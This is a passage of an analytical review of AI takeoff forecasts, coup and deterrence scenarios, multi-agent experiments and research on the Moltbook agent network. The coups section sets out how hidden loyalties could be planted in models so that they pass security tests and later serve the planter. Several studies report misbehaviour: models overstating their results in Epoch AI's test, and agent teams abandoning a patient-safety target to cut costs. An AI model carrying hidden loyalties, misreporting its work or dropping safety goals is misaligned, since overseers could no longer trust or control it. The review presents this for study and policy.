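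The argument depends heavily on the multipliers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains where the later ones come from. It starts from an AI that can replace the best programmers and estimates how long people alone, with no additional compute, would take to get from there to superintelligence. Its middle estimates for the three stages are 4, 19 and 95 years, or 118 years in all. It then assumes that AI speeds up the work by a factor of 5 at the start, 25 after the first stage, 250 after the second and 2,000 at the end, which shortens the total to about one year. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same work would take about 24 years.

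Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for the last of the three stages, and they later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Even the first multiplier is hard to estimate, because researchers also spend time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If coding took half their time, doing it instantly would only double their pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at 5 partly by arguing that a company with unlimited coding labour would organise its experiments better. That may be true, but it is a guess about how laboratories would behave in conditions that none had faced.

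The scenario's dates were also earlier than most of its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". His own middle estimate was later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team chose a year that nearly all of them thought was among the most likely, and accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. The mechanism could operate just as well in 2032, so neither remark counts against it.

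### How a few people could use the lead

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that such a lead could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running. Their ability to refuse is one of the main protections against a coup, and advanced AI could remove that protection by doing their work.

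They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into its models. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later act for the person who planted the loyalty. Or a few insiders could have sole access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power step by step.

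Secrecy matters less to the head of state, who could replace staff openly. Hidden loyalties require secrecy, because a buyer who knew about them would refuse the product. Exclusive access requires that nobody else has a comparable model, and the plotters are safer if nobody knows how good theirs is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend audits for hidden loyalties, sharing the most capable systems among several parties, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

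The argument has a gap between having a better model and controlling a country. The plotters still need people until armies have bought, tested and installed AI that can replace soldiers. A project's own staff may also leak its secrets, as one employee does in *AI 2027*. These obstacles are weaker if the project already supplies the army, or if AI has replaced most of the staff who might object. Alexander expected a less dramatic result. In his summary of the scenario's better ending, power passes by default to a few dozen technology executives and American officials, who are too divided to rule as dictators.

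Fear of such an outcome may be dangerous even if the outcome is unlikely. A team that expects a rival to seize power has an enmity close to 1, the level at which most disasters occur in the race model. A state in the same position can also try to stop the leader, an option not included in the model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on that option. The theory is named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

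AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's security if it loses control. Rivals are in danger either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project beforehand, for example with cyberattacks. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against proposals for a single national project to reach superintelligence first, which they think rivals would notice and would not tolerate.

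For the threat of sabotage to work, rivals have to know early enough to act that the project exists, where its computers are and how far it has got. The builder also has to believe that they know. Let V be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, C what it would lose through sabotage, and p the chance that rivals detect the project and stop it in time. The state is better off not trying only if p is greater than V/(V + C). If gain and loss are equal, rivals need more than a 50% chance of success. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than a 90% chance. The state that most needs deterring, one that thinks superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, is therefore the hardest to deter.

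A project's progress may be the hardest part for outsiders to see. Satellites and power records might reveal a new data centre, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain takes its decisive step without building one. Instead of starting new giant training runs, it improves its existing models almost continuously on the chips it already has. From outside, a company doing this might look much like one answering customers' questions. Sabotage may also fail, even when rivals know exactly what to target. In the same scenario, the American president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which has cut its computers off from outside networks, and the attacks do little damage.

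Poor visibility can also cause attacks on the wrong target. A government that cannot tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary one may attack the ordinary one as a precaution. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that managing this impulse requires the right stabilising measures. They may well be right about the impulse, and if so, it is a reason to let rivals see more, whether or not deterrence is good policy.

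This conflicts with the race model, where seeing a close rival makes both teams less careful. The disagreement is about what a state does when it finds that it is losing. That information is dangerous if the state can only speed up, but it may prevent the race if the state can negotiate or credibly threaten to stop the leader. Secrecy could therefore be disastrous between two nuclear powers, even if the same kind of secrecy seems useful between two companies, which can't attack each other.

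### Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

The runaway lead, the coup by a few insiders and the need for deterrence all matter much more if AI greatly accelerates AI research. By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether it does, and it was mixed.

The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how many hours they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually equalled or beat the skilled people who attempted them. Measurement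 was already a problem by the start of the year, when METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

This is very fast, but slower than *AI 2027*. In that scenario, by March 2027 AI can complete software tasks that would take a person years, with 80% reliability. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in autumn 2028, and only at 50% reliability. Unreleased models may be ahead of public ones, so this comparison may somewhat overstate the gap, but they would have to be almost two years ahead to close it.

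AI that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily speed up research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by Decrypt in October 2026, reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

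Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. They might both be true if each advance is getting harder and AI supplies the extra effort, keeping the index rising at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed. AI would then be important to the company without giving it a runaway lead. Still, an index and a count of code changes are better evidence than a remark in an interview, and the October report attributed the above-trend result to compute and investment.

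Epoch AI, a research group, tested the part of the work that is hardest to automate in the scenario. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. Failure on a single problem does not establish a general limit, but it does show that models which are excellent at coding can be poor at deciding what to code.

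That matches a pattern in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them, and Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. AI research involves writing code, which is easy to check, but also choosing research questions, which is not. A hidden project could therefore speed up its engineering considerably and still be limited mainly by how quickly its researchers have good ideas and its chips can test them.

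On this evidence, a multiplier of 3 at the start of 2027 looks too high for DeepMind, the only company that has reported its own figures in this way. The evidence is consistent with a modest speed-up or none at all. Another developer may be doing much better without disclosing it, or the effect may arrive abruptly once AI can choose experiments as well as run them.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), take the prospect of automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and expect changes in people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects. Their argument applies less to a secret project that uses AI only to improve its own models, because the company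 running it can skip most of the slow work of persuading others to adopt AI. If the company's leaders wanted to use the result to run an army or a government, they would first have to introduce it into those institutions, which would make the project much harder to keep secret.

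## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Experimenters can decide how many agents take part, what information each one has and how much computing power they use. They can also rerun a task without the group, which nobody can do on a live platform. Their results are therefore the most direct evidence on whether linked agents achieve anything that one agent with the same resources would not. However, most of the groups are small and work on tasks chosen for them.

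### Facebook's negotiating programs

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early experiment in which Facebook's AI laboratory trained programs to bargain in English. Two players had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each valued the items differently and could not see the other's values, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a program to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, but it gave in too easily. They then had it practise against a fixed copy of the original program, with rewards for good deals, and simulate where each possible message might lead before it sent one.

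The improved program beat the imitator by an average of 8.3 points to 4.2. It also beat people, by 4.6 to 4.2, but it bargained so hard that 43% of those talks ended without a deal. The imitator lost to people but averaged 4.7 points against them, slightly more than the improved program did.

The researchers kept the copy fixed because the programs' messages drifted away from English when both learned at once. Nothing rewarded them for staying intelligible. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers wanted a program that could bargain with people, so they changed the training and carried on. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and other outlets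 wrongly suggested that the company had panicked.

The study compared ways of training a negotiator, so it isn't evidence that two programs are smarter than one. The drift also depended on training, but as Kahn points out, the agents on Moltbook ran on models that were no longer learning, so their talk of private channels needs another explanation.

### The naming game

Language models can settle on a common convention without anyone telling them to. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which Science Advances published in 2025, tested this with populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step the experimenters paired two agents at random and asked each to pick one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its own last five turns,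 but it did not know that it belonged to a larger group. The game then went like this:

1. In the first round the agents have no history to go on. If they choose at random, two partners match about one time in ten.
2. An agent that has matched keeps its letter, and an agent that has failed usually switches to its partner's. In a version with only two letters, agents did so 99.4% and 97.3% of the time.
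3. By chance, some letters get ahead. Agents that use a common letter match more often and so keep it, while agents that fail against it adopt it.
4. One letter takes over completely. Three of the four models got there by round 15, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even when their agents showed no preference on the first turn. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a game with two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn and 48.7% on their second, neither reliably different from an even split, but 56.3% on their third. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry gave M an advantage, which increased with each further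 match.

The researchers also took populations that had already settled on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert everybody ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have reproduced a known outcome from their training data, since the naming game is a classic of social science. That could well explain why the agents converge. It explains the bias less well, because the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model, as the *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out.

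Whichever side is right, the agents agreed on a letter without learning anything, since any letter would have worked. Ashery and colleagues found a group habit that tests of single agents would miss, which matters for safety but is not a group ability. The habit may still be predictable. According to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), recent work shows that researchers can predict what such a population will do from how a single agent responds.

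### Teams that share a job or a budget

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked one agent and a team of nine copies to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which target the agents would give up.

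In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder, who could not message the other coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and 5 or less with the other two. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour was therefore hard to predict from how capable the model was or how it behaved on its own.

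Treating fewer patients saves money, and the teams had moved towards saving money, apparently because nobody was looking after the goal of treating patients. These gaps therefore do not mean that the teams were incompetent. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes that the problem belongs to somebody else.

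Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model, and the AI that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In addition, all the agents were Claude models.

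*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to a public platform, where each agent works for a different person. It compared a team of these agents with a single coordinator serving everybody, using 77 scenarios in which users compete for something limited, such as clinic appointments or places in a queue. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose members could message one another, and 7% as a team without messages.

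Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, though they still had shared patient notes. When those teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, but no agent had acted on them.

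A coordinator has an advantage because it sees every request and can trade one off against another. But better instructions prevented most of the teams' failures. When Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from any caller and book before hanging up, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The instructions worked because somebody had already diagnosed what was going wrong, and that diagnosis may be difficult on an open network.

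### Can a group beat its best member?

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four different models in a team, let them discuss each question for four rounds and took a majority vote. They used 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Team | Best single model | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
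|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first column and the last, which is as large as 41%. This comparison sets a demanding standard because it assumes that the team always recognises a right answer. The teams did about as well as the best single model, except in mathematics, where they did clearly worse. They did better when told which member was strongest on each question, but the researchers identified that member from the models' actual performance, information a real team would not have.

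In separate ranking exercises with older, cheaper models, teams performed worse than their expert, even when they knew who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones. Compromising also protected teams from a saboteur, because it diluted the saboteur's bad advice.

The results above do not show how a group compares with rivals that have the same resources. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with independent agents using a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. If one agent answers correctly with probability p, then n independent agents produce at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 5, that is 67%. Better ranking of the answers cannot raise this limit, as with the thousand agents who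 each posted a complete answer, so a group that exceeds it must have produced something by interacting.

When four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, all saw the same science question, discussion did not reliably beat a single agent. Discussion made a difference when each agent had only some of the facts and the facts they had in common pointed to a wrong answer. Groups that passed on their private facts were right 96% of the time, while independent agents could be right at most 65% of the time. Groups that exchanged opinions on a message board were right only 37% of the time, because agents drew conclusions from partial facts and others adopted those conclusions.

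This is a real group ability, though He and colleagues created the need for it by dividing the facts among the agents. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%, about two points below the group. The group's advantage over isolated agents was far larger.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a larger gain on 12 long tasks, including mathematical proofs and code for specialised chips, where software could score every attempt. Each setup used 100 agents per task. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

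The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of ten attempts averages μ + 1.54σ and the best of a hundred averages μ + 2.51σ. On a task about classifying the points of a network, agents working alone averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten such teams should score about 92. The teams' higher average more than made up for having fewer attempts. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, and average scores fell on all four tasks when team size increased from 64 agents to 100.

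### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's largest published run was a hundred times bigger, with about 10,000 agents. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Converting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the run cost "millions of dollars". OpenAI and the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had unpublished results on a related problem, dispute the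 credit, and OpenAI denies having seen their work.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff chose the problem and set some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they need not. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in some 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used another AI system to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 50,000 tokens per message, so they evidently put far more effort into working than into talking.

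The run shows that a large directed group of agents can solve a major problem. It does not show how much the group contributed, because there was no control. OpenAI used a new model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version partway through. It reported no attempt by one agent with the same number of tokens, or by 10,000 agents that could not communicate. A hundred agents might have been enough, given more time. The run also does not support the idea that intelligence can emerge unplanned from a network, because OpenAI built the model, chose the problem and steered the search.

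### What separates productive groups from noisy ones

To be productive, a group of agents needs work that its members can divide. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the answer was spread across more documents than any one agent could read. Agents that organised themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20%. When the researchers assigned three agents to read different documents and a fourth to combine the findings, the group scored 93%. Software development can also divide well. In *Agensh* (2026), one agent trying to reproduce an existing program passed 34% of the tests in six hours, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 passed 55%. All had the same amount of time, so total computing grew with the number of agents, and the last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points.

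Much of the benefit of using a group of agents may be speed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a chief executive with up to eight specialists. A single agent given the same number of tokens recovered about four-fifths of the group's gain but took around three times as long. That difference could be decisive for a developer in a race, even if a single agent with enough time could do everything the group can.

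A reliable outside check matters at least as much as the division of work. Wang and colleagues had scoring software and OpenAI had a proof checker, so they could find one good attempt among thousands of bad ones. Pappu and colleagues' teams had only each other's opinions and drifted towards the middle of them. A check can even let a group improve its successors. In an experiment by He and colleagues, four small agents were trained on the plans that a simulator had accepted, and the process was repeated with the new agents. The group's success rate rose from 61% to 95% over four generations. On fresh problems, the gains shrank quickly, from 30 points to 8 and then 2, partly because there was little left to improve. The researchers also had to retrain the model each time, which agents posting on a platform cannot do for themselves.

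Whether a group needs a leader depends on how much its members rely on one another. A leader was necessary when the coders were building parts of the same program or the researchers' agents shared a budget. In Wang and colleagues' teams, every agent could attempt the whole task and read what the others had learned, and adding a manager to assign the work made the results worse.

Coordination also has drawbacks, which grow with the size of the group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 arrangements with equal numbers of tokens and found that every type of group multiplied errors by 4.4 to 17.2 relative to a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building web software used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members, though it did not measure the quality of their work.

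Coordination uses the most tokens when agents have to invent their own organisation. In an experiment by He and colleagues, four identical agents could each read one message or give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything and answer for the group, and accuracy rose from 50% to 68%. But the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, about two-thirds of them on waiting and negotiating. When the researchers appointed the reader in advance, accuracy was 86% with roughly half the tokens. Of the six models they tested, only one organised itself this way often enough to make a clear difference. Better models may learn to do it with fewer tokens, but in these experiments people designed the most productive arrangements.

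## What studies of Moltbook found

The groups in the laboratory were small or closely directed. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, thousands of strangers sent in agents with whatever instructions they liked. Researchers could download most of the site's content, which gave them a huge record of agents interacting without a common task. The record is messy because people could post while pretending to be agents, and much of the research tries to tell the two apart.

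### From launch to sale

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only agents may post, while people watch. Members post in topic-based communities called submolts, and other members comment and vote. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and that by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day.

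Screenshots of the strangest posts spread quickly. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, who once ran Tesla's AI work, called it one of the most "incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had come across. But by 2 February, Fortune was reporting that leading figures in AI, including Karpathy, were begging people not to use the site.

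Researchers at the firm Wiz found that anybody could read Moltbook's database without logging in. It contained about 1.5 million keys, the codes that let software post under an agent's name. According to the database, roughly 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news outlet 404 Media found that a person could use the exposed system to post as any agent on the site. Because of these security problems, Moltbook went offline, cancelled all the keys and reopened on 3 February.

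Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had already hired Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, the software that most of the agents run on. Sam Altman thought that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not.

### How an agent takes part

OpenClaw is a free program that connects an AI model to the owner's files, accounts and tools and keeps the model running. The owner picks the model and can describe the agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md. To join Moltbook, the agent registers, and its owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The agent then installs a set of instructions from the site.

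From then on, a timer called the heartbeat triggers most of the agent's activity. At each beat, OpenClaw wakes the agent, which loads its files, fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and goes through it. The agent checks the feed, may comment or post, and then goes dormant until the next beat. Beats were at least four hours apart until 5 February, when the site shortened the interval to 30 minutes. An agent can also respond between beats when another agent mentions it, and its owner can tell it what to post at any time. The content of a post may therefore come from the model, the owner's files, the site's checklist or a person dictating it, and readers see the same kind of text in every case.

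The owner's file, SOUL.md, has a large effect on how an agent writes. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each about 400 times. Among those that used the same model and differed only in SOUL.md, one averaged 9 words per contribution and another 261. An agent with instructions to argue in its file used phrases of disagreement at three times the rate of one with the default file. There was only one agent for each personality, but a 28-fold difference in length is unlikely to be due to chance.

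Moltbook's instructions also affect how agents behave. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared activity before and after six changes to those instructions. When the site limited what agents could do on their first day, the average number of actions newcomers took that day fell from 33 to 4. When a new checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. General advice had much less effect. The instructions encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but 97.3% of comments never got an upvote.

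These comparisons have no control group, and the one involving cryptocurrency is weaker than it looks. After the site banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community, such posts fell there by 83%, but their share of that community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the drop came from a general decline in posting. Still, the comparisons involving the first-day limits and the new checklist are good evidence that a text file caused some of what looked like the mood of a crowd.

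### Telling agents from people by their timing

Li tried to find out how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. The method assumes that an agent following its heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, while an agent repeatedly prompted by its owner posts less regularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean.

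Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours, so the average interval is four hours for both:

- The first waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The standard deviation is 0.71 hours, and the coefficient is 0.71 / 4, or 0.18.
- The second waits half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours. The standard deviation is 5.8 hours, and the coefficient is 1.44.

Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. Of the 55,932 agents that posted in the first fourteen days, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. The other 82% posted too rarely to be classified. Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

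Li used the shutdown to check the classification. All the old keys had stopped working, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular posters, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people are behind the irregular posters.

This check is not very convincing. Owners of fully automatic agents also had to reconnect them, so the order of return mainly shows which owners were paying attention. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more often, but that is a guess. Li also gives a contradictory account, in which heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconnecting and came back before the human operators did. The length of the shutdown is also unclear. Li puts it at 44 hours but gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, which Li mentions elsewhere,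 would fit the 44-hour figure. However, Li also counts 101 comments from a single group of accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly closed.

Li also searched posts for other signs of human involvement: promotional language, phrases suggesting that an agent had finished an assigned task, and forced talk about being an AI. None of these had a significant association with irregular posting (Cramér's V was 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and neither did the characteristics of the owners' accounts on X. Li concludes that timing and content reflect different kinds of human influence. That may be right, but it leaves the shutdown as the main support for the method, and Li acknowledges having no set of posts whose true origin was known.

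### Automatic agents that look human

An agent can post irregularly without human help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its wake-ups scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them.

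Random skipping cannot push the score above 1, but interruptions can. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for 30 intervals, with one 44-hour gap while the site is down, scores 1.34. An agent that posts at 30 four-hour intervals and then, after the heartbeat changed on 5 February, at 240 half-hour intervals scores 1.24. Li's method would label both agents human-influenced, although no person is involved. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but mentions no adjustment for the shutdown or the new heartbeat. When Li looked only at 7 to 10 February, after both disruptions, the autonomous share was 39.3%. These artefacts probably don't fully explain the low share, though, because it was just 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February.

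Observations of individual agents support the same conclusion. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March and found that 99 of them acted at irregular intervals. The busiest had a median of 0.012 seconds between actions, too fast for any person. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the results are not directly comparable. But the Zerhoudi results show that a plainly automatic program can still be highly irregular, since it may act in bursts and then go quiet.

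Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, replies to Li that irregular posting is only weak evidence of a person, though posting on the exact half-hour, day and night, for a week is strong evidence of automation. An agent may act off schedule because another agent mentioned it, a failed request had to be repeated, or its owner closed a laptop. Lewis describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that published 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two, each over 700 characters long, that appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart.

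Speed of that kind proves that software did the posting, but not that it chose the subject, since an owner can write one instruction and let a program produce a thousand posts from it. Regular timing does not prove that an agent acted on its own either, because a person can schedule prompts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* concludes more generally that public traces cannot settle how far the agents made their own decisions. The 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of frequent posters with uneven timing, and the share that people were steering might be higher or lower.

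### Where the viral posts came from

Li also traced six of the themes that made Moltbook famous. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the first author to use them, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share after reopening | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
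| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. That would be unsurprising even if people had played no part in starting them. Only four of the first authors had a timing classification, and if 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, four picked at random would include none about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

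The falls after reopening are also hard to interpret. Li treats a drop of more than half as a sign that a theme depended on people. But "my human" fell almost fourfold, even though Li traces it to the site's instructions, which included an invitation for agents to share something they had helped their human with. The mix of posts also changed at the same time, with less casual chat and more promotion, so a theme could have shrunk just because different agents came back.

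The consciousness theme illustrates the difficulty. Its first post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought such sophisticated writing pointed to a careful human author, but any current language model can produce it. An agent called Dominus appears to have written the post, since Lewis mentions a post by Dominus titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too quickly for a person to have typed it. Its owner may still have suggested the post's topic.

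Other evidence against the viral posts is stronger than their timing. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Because the database was open, anyone could have written the rest. A language model trained on a great deal of science fiction, whose default character file includes the line "You're becoming someone", can also write about its own consciousness without human help and without being conscious. The posts therefore do not support Musk's remark, whether people or models wrote them.

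### Wide conversations without depth

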